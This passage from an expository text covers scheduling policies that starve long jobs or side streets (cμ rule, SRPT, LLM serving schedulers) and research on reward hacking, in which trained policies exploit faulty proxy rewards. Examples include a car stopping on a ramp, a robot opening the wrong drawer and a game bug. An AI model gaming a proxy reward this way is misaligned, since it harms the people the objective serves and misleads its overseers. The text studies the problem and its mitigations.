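The signal example depends on the time lost in switching from one road to the other. Minimising an average can also leave a queue neglected when switching takes no time. The classical result on this is the *cμ rule*, which applies to one server with several queues. Under this rule, the server takes its next customer from the non-empty queue with the largest product c_i × μ_i, where c_i is the cost per unit of time of keeping a customer in queue i waiting, and μ_i is the rate at which the server completes customers from that queue.

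*The cμ rule revisited* (Buyukkoc, Varaiya and Walrand, 1985) gives a two-page proof that this policy minimises the expected cost of waiting. Suppose an optimal policy serves customer j first and customer i later, although c_i × μ_i is larger than c_j × μ_j. Swapping the two saves c_i × μ_i for each step that i would have waited and adds c_j × μ_j for each step that j now waits. The swap lowers the total cost, so the original policy was not optimal.

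The proof needs several conditions:

- Waiting costs are linear, so the tenth minute costs as much as the first.
- The server can drop one customer for another at any step, without losing time.
- The chance that a service ends in the next step does not depend on how long it has already lasted.

The result holds for any pattern of arrivals, and for both discounted and long-run average costs. *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs* (Van Mieghem, 1994) traces the rule to Smith, who considered jobs that are all present at the start, and to Cox and Smith, who allowed random arrivals.

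The product c × μ does not depend on the size of a group or on how long anyone has waited. When waiting costs are equal, the customers who are quickest to serve go first, which in computing means running the shortest jobs first. A slow customer's priority never improves with waiting. The low-priority queue is served only when the others are empty, which seldom happens near full capacity. In the simplest case, with two classes, random arrivals and no interruptions, the lower class waits 1/(1 − load) times as long as the upper one, or five times as long at 80% load and twenty times at 95%. *An asymptotic optimality result for the multiclass queue with finite buffers* (2014) describes the limit, in which almost the whole queue consists of the lowest-priority class.

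*A Simple Policy for Multiple Queues with Size-Independent Service Times* (2013) lists traffic control among the rule's applications. The rule fits the example as a guide to priority. The main road clears 0.5 cars a second, while a lone side-street car takes 15 seconds of the junction's time, so the side-street driver's waiting would have to count 7.5 times as much as a main-road driver's to get priority. But the rule's optimality proof does not apply to traffic signals, because they lose time at every change.

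### When an average does not produce neglect

Drivers on a small road avoid long waits when each stop adds little to the total waiting time. In the smooth-flow example, the best interval between stops grows with the square root of the waiting time that one stop adds, which depends on how busy the main road is.

| Main road flow | Cost of one stop | Best interval | Mean wait, side street |
|---|---|---|---|
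| 0.1 vehicles/s | 14 | 58 s | 29 s |
| 0.2 vehicles/s | 38 | 95 s | 47 s |
| 0.4 vehicles/s | 225 | 232 s | 116 s |
| 0.45 vehicles/s | 506 | 349 s | 174 s |

Under the same reward, waits on the same side street are acceptable at night but too long in the rush hour, so a controller tested only in light traffic will look fair.

Small groups are also safe when they are as quick to serve as everyone else and each extra minute of waiting carries a larger penalty than the last. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) describes two classes of jobs with equal service rates and the same rising penalty per minute of waiting, but different arrival rates. First come, first served is then optimal, so rarity alone does not put a class at a disadvantage. If the penalty per minute is constant and switching between classes carries no penalty, every order of service gives the same average, so minimising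 the average neither favours nor discourages starving the smaller class.

Van Mieghem generalised the cμ rule to marginal delay costs that rise with waiting time. The server multiplies each class's service rate by the current marginal cost of its longest-waiting job and serves the class with the largest product, so priority increases with time waited. He proved that this is approximately optimal near full capacity. As evidence that real delay costs rise this way, he noted that manufacturers commonly expedite orders that have waited too long. In the traffic example, squaring each driver's wait before averaging shortens the best interval from 232 seconds to 75, the shortest that the main road can sustain. A later section covers rewritten objectives of this kind.

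Another safeguard is to average over roads instead of drivers. *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* (2018) gives the rule for minimising a weighted sum of each class's mean wait. Priority goes to the class with the largest c/ρ, where c is the class's weight and ρ is the share of the server's time it needs. With equal weights, the class with the lightest load goes first. In the example, weighting the two roads' mean waits equally also shortens the interval to 75 seconds. Minimising "average waiting time" can therefore favour either road, depending on whether the program averages over drivers or over roads.

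### What trained controllers did

The calculations describe the best possible policy, which training may never reach. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a simulation of an eight-lane junction in which one controller was trained to minimise the average wait across all lanes, and a second was also rewarded for treating the lanes equally. Over 20 runs, the first averaged 420.72 time steps of waiting and the second 427.05, but the first spread its waits unevenly across the lanes. Fairer treatment raised the average wait by 1.5%, a small increase of the kind the example predicts, though the results are preliminary and cover one junction.

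Hand-written rules can produce this pattern too. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021) tests an adaptive one, SOTL, at a junction with steady main-road traffic and bursts on the minor road. SOTL let more main-road drivers through without waiting than the other controllers did, but gave the minor road a much longer tail of extreme waits.

The largest of these experiments measured starvation directly. Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, simulated 18 junctions in Colorado Springs where self-driving cars regulated the traffic instead of signals. A learned policy controlled whether each self-driving car within 30 metres of a junction stopped or went, and the human drivers behind had to follow. The share of self-driving cars ranged from 40% to 90%, with ten runs at each level. The researchers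 evaluated the second half of each 1,000-second run.

Islam and Li's measure, *maximum starvation time*, is the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds. They compared fixed signals with three learned systems. The first was the efficiency-trained policy from *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). The second was a policy they trained with a penalty on the variance of queue lengths across the eight directions of traffic. The third combined this second policy with a routing system that sends self-driving cars to junctions that have too few of them.

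| Share of self-driving cars | Efficiency-trained policy | Penalty for unequal queues | Penalty and routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 437.1 s | 242.5 s | 281.0 s |
| 50% | 344.2 s | 254.9 s | 210.6 s |
| 60% | 269.9 s | 228.7 s | 177.3 s |
| 70% | 272.1 s | 196.2 s | 108.6 s |
| 80% | 330.1 s | 191.8 s | 151.9 s |
| 90% | 374.8 s | 139.5 s | 69.7 s |

The fixed signals scored 500 seconds, the whole evaluation period, so at least one approach had an average wait above a minute throughout. Islam and Li call this complete gridlock, but their other figures suggest milder congestion, since 622 vehicles still finished their trips in those 500 seconds and 99% of waits were no longer than 135 seconds. An approach where every driver gets through after 70 seconds would also score 500. Although the fixed signals were still a poor standard of fairness, the efficiency-trained policy had a longer 99th-percentile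 wait than they did at two of the six levels, 151 seconds at 40% and 143 at 60%.

The policy with the penalty showed no loss of efficiency. When 40% of cars were self-driving, its average wait was 5.69 seconds, compared with 6.42 for the efficiency-trained policy and 7.09 for the signals. When 90% were self-driving, its average wait was a third lower than the efficiency-trained policy's. These averages include only time spent standing within 30 metres of a junction. The average delay over the whole trip was 47 seconds under the signals and between 16 and 26 seconds under the learned policies.

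A penalty for unequal queues cannot lower the average wait if a policy has already minimised it, so the efficiency-trained policy was evidently not at that optimum. Wang and colleagues scored each self-driving car on the average wait in its own direction, positive for going and negative for stopping, with a deduction for conflicts. This score left out drivers on the other approaches, so it did not reward the lowest overall average wait. The starvation in this experiment may therefore have come from that omission or from imperfect training, rather than from minimising an average.

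The experiment also doesn't show that the penalty caused the whole improvement. Islam and Li gave their policy advance warning of conflicts and penalised risky entries as well, and they did not test the changes separately. At 90%, the safety system overrode 2.85% of their policy's decisions to go and 20.58% of the efficiency-trained policy's. Fewer blocked entries could by themselves have shortened the queues on every approach.

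## Long jobs and missed deadlines in computing and dispatch

A long job on a computer is like the quiet side street, because the cμ rule puts it last when waiting costs are equal.

### A ten-second job among one-second jobs

In this invented example, a machine starts a 10-second job at time 0, and a 1-second job arrives every 1.25 seconds from then on. The short jobs alone would keep the machine busy 80% of the time.

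If the machine works in order of arrival, the first short job waits 8.75 seconds, the next waits 8.5, and the queue has cleared by the 36th short job. If short jobs may interrupt the long one, they don't wait. The long job then runs for the first 1.25 seconds, and after that only in the quarter-second gaps between short jobs. A third rule, *shortest remaining processing time* (SRPT), always runs the job with the least work left, so the long job gains priority once it has less than a second left to run.

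| Rule | Long job finishes at | Short jobs' total wait |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 10 s | 157.5 s |
| SRPT | 42 s | 1.5 s |
| Strict priority to short jobs | 45 s | 0 s |

Strict priority delays the long job by 35 seconds and saves the others 157.5 seconds in total, which is 4.5 seconds saved for each second lost. That ratio is the same at every load below 100%, but the long job takes 9/(1 − load) seconds to finish, where load counts only the short jobs.

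| Load from short jobs | Long job finishes at |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18 s |
| 80% | 45 s |
| 95% | 180 s |
| 99% | 900 s |
| 100% | never |

In the last row, a short job arrives every second. If jobs ran in order of arrival, every short job would wait 9 seconds for as long as they kept coming, so nine jobs would be waiting at any moment. Strict priority still gives a lower average wait, even though the long job waits forever, because it is the only job waiting.

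### When favouring short jobs hurts almost nobody

Comparing SRPT with order of arrival exaggerates the harm to the long job, because that job happened to come first. Many systems instead use *processor sharing*, which divides the machine equally among all the jobs present. Under that rule the long job finishes at 37.6 seconds, only 4.4 seconds sooner than under SRPT, because the short jobs take up most of the machine either way. The short jobs gain a lot from SRPT, since under processor sharing each would eventually take nearly 5 seconds instead of 1.

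*Analysis of SRPT Scheduling* (Bansal and Harchol-Balter, 2001) made this comparison for one server with random arrivals, concentrating on workloads where a few jobs are enormous. It found the unfairness of SRPT "surprisingly small". *Scheduling* (Harchol-Balter, 2013) proves an "All-Can-Win" theorem for the same two rules. If the load is at most one half, jobs of every size do at least as well on average under SRPT, whatever the mix of sizes.

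The reason takes a few lines. Write ρ for the total load, ρ_t for the load from jobs no longer than t, and λ for the number of arrivals per second. Under equal sharing, a job of size x takes x/(1 − ρ) seconds on average. Under SRPT it takes

A/(1 − ρ_x)² + ∫₀ˣ dt/(1 − ρ_t), where A = ½ λ × the mean of min(job size, x)².

The first term is the wait before the job first runs, which is at most A/(1 − ρ)². The second is the time from then until the job finishes, which is shorter than x/(1 − ρ) by at least 2A/(1 − ρ) because only jobs with less work left can interrupt it. This reduction is at least as large as the initial wait whenever 1/(1 − ρ) is at most 2, or equivalently when the load is at most 50%.

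When load is above half of capacity, the outcome depends on the job sizes. In *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*, Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues modified a web server to send small files first and replayed an hour of traffic from the 1998 football World Cup, about a million requests. At 95% load, only 500 of the requests finished later than under equal sharing. At 80% load, the average response time for the largest file rose by a factor of 1.2, while small files arrived up to ten times sooner.

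Large files did so well because a tiny fraction of the requests, those for the largest files, made up more than half of the traffic. A fairly large file therefore had priority over much of the load, and the server was soon free to send even the largest. In the ten-second example, by contrast, the favoured jobs make up most of the work. Long jobs starve only when the favoured jobs alone use close to the machine's full capacity, so that load is worth calculating before adopting such a rule.

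The web server, which approximated SRPT with six size classes, also had a safeguard against starvation. Harchol-Balter and colleagues advise setting the last cutoff so that the largest 0.5 to 1% of requests share the lowest-priority class, which they call necessary to prevent starvation. They also cite a proof by Bender and others that SRPT can delay a large file by an arbitrarily large multiple of its own duration if requests arrive in the worst possible pattern.

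Judging a scheduler by its tail wait does not necessarily protect long jobs either. *SPLIT* (Li, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf, 2026) reports that when a few jobs are enormous, strict priority to short jobs is optimal for the extreme tail on a single server, and any priority for large jobs makes that tail worse. Some "sympathy" for large jobs does help on several parallel servers, and the paper gives the first policies with optimal tails for that case.

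### What DeepRM did with large jobs

SRPT is a hand-written rule, whereas *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepRM, a scheduler that learns its own. DeepRM is a small neural network that chooses which of the first ten waiting jobs to start, based on what they need and how full the simulated cluster is. It cannot interrupt a running job. In the simulated workload, 80% of the jobs lasted 1 to 3 time steps and the rest lasted 10 to 15.

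The main objective was to minimise average *slowdown*, which is the time from a job's arrival to its completion divided by the job's duration. Mao and colleagues chose this measure to avoid a bias towards large jobs. At each time step the reward was minus the sum of 1/duration over all unfinished jobs. An unfinished 2-step job therefore lowered the reward by 0.5 per step and a 12-step job by 0.083, a sixth as much.

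At 110% load, DeepRM held a job back in 23.4% of time steps although the cluster had room for it, and more than 99% of the jobs it held back were long. Keeping the space free let short jobs start as soon as they arrived. Compared with Tetris*, a hand-written rule that weighs short duration against how well a job fits, DeepRM gave short jobs a much lower slowdown and large jobs a higher one. DeepRM learned to reserve this space without being programmed to. The policy resembles the traffic signal that leaves a driver at the red light until a second car comes, but DeepRM reserves capacity for jobs that have not arrived yet.

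Mao and colleagues also trained a version to minimise average completion time, with a reward of minus one per unfinished job. They compared both versions at 130% load.

| Scheduler | Average slowdown | Average completion time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, trained on slowdown | 2.81 | 17.55 |
| DeepRM, trained on completion time | 4.16 | 15.08 |
| Tetris* | 4.59 | 16.25 |
| Shortest job first | 4.89 | 16.59 |

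Each version did best on the metric its reward measured, but the version trained on slowdown had a longer average completion time than both hand-written rules. If the operators wanted early completion and used slowdown as a proxy, this would be reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, with Tetris* as the trusted policy. That assumes the two rewards correlate under Tetris*, which is likely, because every extra unfinished job lowers both. If the operators wanted low slowdown, the result would not be reward hacking.

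These small experiments with artificial jobs show large jobs waiting longer, but not starvation. A training episode ended only when every job had finished. The reward counts each job until it finishes, and the version that matches total slowdown has no discounting. A policy could therefore never abandon a large job for good in training, as it could in a cluster that never empties.

### Schedulers for language models

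Serving a large language model raises the same problem, but no one knows in advance how long a job will be, because the model writes its answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time until it stops. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) describes order of arrival as the default in systems such as vLLM, a widely used serving program, with the drawback that one long answer can hold up many short ones.

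Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Scheduling by Learning to Rank*, trained a small language model to rank requests by expected answer length, then served the shortest first. The shortest-first rule was written by hand, so no policy learned to improve the metric by neglecting long requests. In a burst of 2,000 requests, average latency per token was 46% to 78% lower than when requests were served in order of arrival, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

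Latency per token, the main measure in these tests, is the total time a request takes divided by the number of tokens in its answer. A 10-second wait therefore adds 1 second per token to a 10-token answer but only 0.01 seconds per token to a 1,000-token answer. As with slowdown, delaying a long request worsens the measure much less than delaying a short one by the same amount.

Fu and colleagues were aware of the risk and added a second measure and a safeguard. The measure is a user's longest wait for any token, including the first. The safeguard counts the scheduling steps in which a request does not run and, when the count reaches a set threshold, gives the request priority for a limited number of steps. The safeguard cut the longest wait, averaged over all requests, by a factor of up to 3.4. It raised latency by less than 10% in most tests and less than 30% in all of them. Because the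 reduction is an average, a few requests may still have very long waits, and the improvement for the worst-off users may be larger or smaller.

Because the scheduler acts on predictions, a user with a quick question also goes to the back of the queue if the predicted answer is long. Fu and colleagues measured how well their predicted ranking matched the true order, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. One predictor scored 0.62 on the kind of prompts it was trained on and 0.40 on another collection.

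Later schedulers keep the same basic safeguard. *Ranking Before Serving* (2025) lets the operator set the threshold to match the latency that an application promises. *Clairvoyant* (2026), which serves one request at a time, promotes the request that has waited longest once its wait passes a timeout. With the chosen timeout, the reported increase in 95th-percentile latency for long requests is below 20%.

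In the ten-second example, a timeout lets the long job finish sooner but delays the short jobs. If the long job takes over the machine after 20 seconds, it finishes at 25 seconds instead of 45. The short jobs then wait 52.5 seconds in total, though none waits more than 5. Under sustained overload, nearly every request passes the timeout, so a rule that always promotes the longest-waiting request goes back to serving requests in order of arrival.

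Researchers disagree on whether long requests starve without such safeguards. *Clairvoyant* treats starvation under a steady stream of short requests as a mathematical certainty. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) tested several schedulers at about 99% load, with 90% short requests and 10% long ones, and found no starvation under any of them. However, it tested for starvation by checking whether later long requests fared systematically worse than earlier ones, so a system in which every long job took 900 seconds, as in the 99% row above, would pass.

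The workload also matters. The short requests in that test produced about 100 tokens each and the long ones 6,000. The short ones made up only about 13% of the output, so giving them priority could hardly crowd out the rest. The result is good evidence for services with a similar mix, but not for those where short requests alone use nearly all of the machine's capacity.

### When lateness stops counting

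Many services promise a *service-level objective*, such as an answer within five seconds, and measure *goodput*, the number of requests per second that meet it. Goodput gives a request no protection from a long wait once it has missed its deadline, because it can no longer add to the score and serving it takes time from requests that still can.

Suppose a server handles one request per second, one request arrives each second, and each is due five seconds after it arrives. The server stalls for ten seconds and then resumes.

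| Policy after the stall | On time, of the first 60 requests | Never answered |
|---|---|---|
| Serve in order of arrival | 0 | 0 |
| Drop the five oldest requests | 55 | 5 |

If the server works in order, it answers everyone ten seconds after they asked, and it never catches up because new requests use all its capacity. Dropping five requests puts every later one back on time. That may well be the right decision, especially if those five users get an immediate error message and can try again. But goodput is the same whether the server answers the five users one second late, sends them an error or leaves them waiting indefinitely.

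Scoring a scheduler by how many requests meet their deadlines rewards it for rejecting long requests first. If all requests have the same deadline and the server is overloaded, rejecting one 10-second request makes room for ten 1-second requests, a gain of nine. Fu and colleagues tested schedulers under a similar incentive, giving each one 10,000 prompts and counting the answers completed within five minutes. On one set of prompts, the scheduler that worked in order of arrival completed 1,348 answers and the shortest-first scheduler completed 4,434. They presented this as a benefit for generating training data, where short samples are sometimes preferable, and noted that the gain would be minor where short samples are not preferable. If the prompts had come from customers, the same count would have rewarded leaving the prompts that needed long answers until last.

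A timeout offers little protection unless it is well below the deadline. If a scheduler promotes a request only after its deadline has passed, the promotion can't improve goodput, and a policy trained on goodput would do better to drop the request. Dropped requests can also be left out of the average, just as SUMO's default records omit unfinished trips. *Clairvoyant* discards a queued request when the user disconnects, and a ride-hailing average may cover only the passengers who were picked up.

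A deadline score can reward an ambulance dispatch policy for neglecting patients who live far away. In a hypothetical example, a town has one crew, and the policy scores a point for each patient the crew reaches within eight minutes. A village lies fifteen minutes away, so a call from there misses the target even if the crew leaves at once. The trip would occupy the crew for an hour, during which the town has on average half a call that the crew could otherwise have reached in time. Holding the crew back therefore earns half a point on average, compared with none for sending it to the village. The comparison is the same an hour later, so the score still favours leaving the village patient waiting.

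The example illustrates an incentive and is not evidence that any trained dispatcher behaves this way. Testing for this behaviour would require waiting times broken down by area, including the full waiting times for calls that missed the target.

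## When stronger policies exploit the proxy and when they do not

A reward that favours leaving a village patient waiting has no effect until a policy finds that behaviour. A weak policy may never find it, but a stronger one may. Pan and colleagues, whose simulations produced the car that stops on the ramp, tested this by training policies of different strengths on faulty rewards. They scored each policy on both the proxy and the true reward.

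### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

The traffic simulator covered the on-ramp and a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The epidemic simulator modelled the spread of Covid-19 with data from Austin, Texas. Each day the policy received test results and raised, lowered or kept the restrictions, which had five levels. Every five minutes, the policy in the insulin simulator chose a dose for a patient with type 1 diabetes, based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. The fourth simulator was the Atari game Riverraid, in which the policy flew a plane over a river and received only the screen's pixels as input.

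The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies that together cover the three kinds of fault described in the first section: wrong weights, a wrong concept (a different quantity in place of the intended one) and too narrow a scope. For each proxy, they trained networks of different widths and depths. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator.

| Simulator | What is wrong with the proxy | Kind of fault | Larger networks lowered the true reward | Sudden shift |
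|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
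| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival with little shooting instead of points | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, it fell because of a *sudden behaviour shift*, meaning that the policy behaved in a qualitatively different way beyond a certain network size. (Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, which is confusing here because traffic lights also have phases.) With the speed proxy, for instance, policies with smaller networks merged but those with larger networks did not, which tests on the smaller networks alone would not have led anyone to expect.

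The researchers chose the proxies and decided how faulty to make them, so five in nine can't be taken as an estimate of how often faulty rewards do harm. The comparison between kinds of fault has the same limitation. Wrong weights did harm in only one case out of four, but a wrong weight can be anything from slightly off to so small that its term has almost no effect.

Pan and colleagues also strengthened policies in three other ways, each in one simulator.

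| What they increased | Simulator | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Precision of the car's acceleration | Traffic | About the same | Fell |
| Share of the population tested | Epidemic | About the same | Fell slightly |

The Riverraid proxy looks harmless in the larger table, and it was when the network grew, but the first row here shows that it was harmful when training went on for longer. In the other two rows, the policies got worse without any rise in proxy reward. Several policies may have scored about equally well on the proxy, and training may have settled on a worse one when the agent had finer control or better information.

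### What the larger networks did

In the epidemic simulator, the proxy included public health and the economy but not politics. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so they did well on both of the proxy's aims. Their true reward fell because it included a political cost for imposing strict rules while the public saw few signs of infection. A health official might well prefer the larger networks' policy and think the flaw lies in the political term.

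The insulin policies raise the same difficulty. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the expected cost to a patient with little money, using prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, preventing a visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units, and the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. A patient with good insurance would probably still choose that treatment. Two of the five harmful cases therefore count as harmful only under a true reward that reasonable people could reject, whereas hardly anyone would defend leaving a driver stuck on a ramp.

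The Riverraid proxy that rewarded survival with little shooting did no harm because the skill it required also earned points. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, and the game gives points for passing checkpoints, so their scores rose even though they shot less. The exceptions were the policies that found the bug that freezes the plane.

### Why a positive correlation gave no protection

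In most of the cases where Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, it was positive, but some of those proxies still caused harm. In an invented example of how this can happen, a self-driving car on the ramp does one of three things before training.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges smoothly | 49% | 10 | 10 |
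| Merges clumsily | 49% | 5 | 5 |
| Stops on the ramp | 2% | 12 | 0 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.80 because stopping is too rare to affect it much, but stopping has the highest proxy score. The shares come from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which makes the same point about a text generator with one rare bad answer.

Many training methods penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a standard formula for the policy that best balances the proxy reward against such a penalty:

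new share of a behaviour ∝ old share × e^(k × proxy score),

where k is the strength of the optimisation. Applied to the three behaviours, it gives these results.

| k | Share of runs that stop on the ramp | Mean proxy score | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 23% | 10.4 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 69% | 11.4 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 94% | 11.9 | 0.6 |

At first, training mostly replaces clumsy merging with smooth merging, which improves both scores. Once little clumsy merging is left, the only way to raise the proxy further is to stop more often. Under this formula, the true score rises while the two scores correlate positively under the *current* policy and falls once that correlation turns negative, which happens here just before k reaches 0.5. A correlation measured before training therefore predicts only how the first steps of training will affect the true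 score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for proxies with occasional enormous errors, where the correlation fades under strong optimisation and can turn negative.

This does not fully explain the measurements, since the correlation was usually still positive, though lower, in fully trained policies. Pan and colleagues compared runs of one policy at a time, and those runs probably differ mostly by luck. A severe outbreak, for example, lowers both the proxy and the true reward. Comparing runs of one policy cannot reveal exploitation, because exploitation is a difference between policies.

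The correlation was still somewhat informative, since the pairs of rewards with very high correlation showed no reward hacking and the negatively correlated pair showed the most. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, also found that alignment with the true objective affected how often hacking occurred, across 15 environments and five training algorithms. That study counted hacking with an automatic detector, and about a fifth of the detector's alarms were false.

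### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that judges success from camera images. Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and wrongly opened the upper one in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's score raised correct openings by 10.2 percentage points and wrong openings by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of the task raised correct openings by 13.9 points and left wrong openings almost unchanged.

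Most early attempts achieved little and scored badly, and the average score over all attempts was 0.32. Attempts that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.61 and those that opened the right one averaged 0.64. Both scores were far above the overall average, so both behaviours became more common. At every checkpoint, wrong openings increased with distance from the starting policy. A physical arm showed the same pattern, opening the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training on Robometer and in 10% after training on the simulator's record.

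If the true reward is the success rate, this is not reward gaming, because success rose. For an operator who also cares about the upper drawer, the robot got worse in that respect, and the success rate does not show it, much as average waiting time can fall while waits on a side street grow. In a separate set of runs, which selected among fixed noise patterns instead of retraining the network, one of the stronger settings concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour. Wrong openings then predominated, and success fell too.

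The second task shows that training on a flawed reward can also remove a failure. The arm had to stack a bright red cube and leave a decoy alone, and it chose a cube mainly by position. Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks from one position. With a similar-looking decoy in that position, training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, training cut wrong stacks from 18% to zero. Luo and colleagues predicted both results before training, as well as a third in which wrong stacks also disappeared.

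Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the general argument for language models. Whether a method exploits the scorer depends on where the scorer's errors lie relative to what the policy already does. A method that moves far from its starting point may go where the scorer is accurate, while a small change can reach a nearby exploit. The robot experiments support this, but they cover only two tasks and vary the training, not the size of the network, so they do not repeat Pan and colleagues' main experiment.

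### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study rewards that omit some of what people care about. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each, but the proxy includes only some of them. The attributes are subject to a shared limit, such as the green time at a junction, and once that limit is reached, one attribute can increase only if another decreases.

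Their first theorem is that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Suppose the reward omits the side street, which still gets one more second of green than the equipment requires. Moving that second to the main road would raise the proxy, so optimisation has not yet converged.

Their example has four attributes whose squares can sum to at most 100, and the true utility is the sum of the attributes. Suppose the two attributes in the proxy start at 1 each and the two omitted ones at 7 each, for a total of 16. If optimisation shifts resources evenly from the omitted pair to the proxy pair, the total rises to 20 when all four attributes reach 5. It then falls to 14.1 when the proxy's attributes reach 7.07 and the others reach zero. The designers would see nothing wrong until the total began to fall.

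The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimisation then drives utility below any given level. For a traffic signal, the second condition is the one that matters in practice. An enforced minimum green in every cycle limits how badly the policy can serve a street that the reward ignores, but without one a driver's wait has no upper limit.

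These theorems describe the end state of complete optimisation. A weak policy still wastes resources, so a stronger one can improve the omitted attributes along with the proxy, as happened in Riverraid. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model and finds conditions under which some proxies are catastrophic even though they include every attribute.

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, reports a close physical parallel in a simulated walking robot. After he removed the penalty on turning at the waist, the waist joint stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step. He explains this by suggesting that even a slight indirect benefit from turning pushes the joint to its limit when nothing in the reward opposes it. The policy's logged reward was nevertheless higher than the corrected policy's (27.4 against 25.7), and it fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%). This is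 one robot and one series of training runs, but it shows that the usual statistics can look healthy even when a policy has a fault like this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The policy can keep the omitted attributes at their current values, which is difficult when nobody has listed them, or people can revise the proxy regularly to include what currently matters most. In their model, combining the two leads to the best possible outcome. The guarantee for revision alone also requires that the policy wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often people revise the proxy.

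### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As in the first section, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies, and each reward is a direction. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides, because no frequency can be negative and the frequencies must be consistent with how traffic moves.

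Suppose a traffic signal can raise the proxy in two ways. Let x measure how often it keeps the main road green while a side-street car waits, and y how often it times the green to a group of arriving main-road cars. x can be at most 5 and y at most 2. The proxy is x + 2y, and the true reward is −x + 3y. Training starts with x and y at zero and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

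| Point on the path | Proxy, x + 2y | True reward, −x + 3y | A different true reward, 3x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1, y = 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 5, y = 2 | 9 | 1 | 17 |

At first, both habits grow and the true reward rises with the proxy, as it must when their directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the signal has timed its green to every group of cars, y can't increase further. Only increasing x can then raise the proxy, and this lowers the true reward.

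The true reward does not always fall when training reaches a limit. The last column shows a city that gives far more weight to its main road, and its true reward keeps rising to the end. Both true rewards are exactly 45 degrees from the proxy, so we cannot tell from the angle which case applies.

Karwowski and colleagues' *early-stopping rule* guards against the worse case. The designer chooses an angle θ that the true reward is sure not to exceed, and stops before the first step for which

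gain in proxy return ÷ distance between the two policies < sin θ × length of the proxy direction.

In the example, the first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance and the second gains 1, while the threshold for 45 degrees is 1.58. Training therefore stops at the corner. That saves 4 points if the true reward is the first one and forfeits 12 if it is the second. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the rule should follow Corollary 1.)

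The researchers tested this on small artificial problems, such as grids and random networks of states, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but using it lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of problem. That is a large loss when most runs would not have fallen anyway, and the researchers recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

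The rule's guarantee depends on θ, the designer's assumed limit on how far the true reward lies from the proxy. If the true reward lies further away, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Estimating θ directly requires some measurements of the true reward, such as expert judgements. The rule also assumes that each step of training gains less proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before. When that assumption fails, training may stop at a poor point, but it still avoids a fall in true reward. For a large controller, the designer has to estimate visit frequencies from simulated runs, which is slow and noisy.

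Training for less time does not necessarily prevent reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* used shorter training runs on the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks to save computing time, and the faulty proxies still consistently produced reward hacking.

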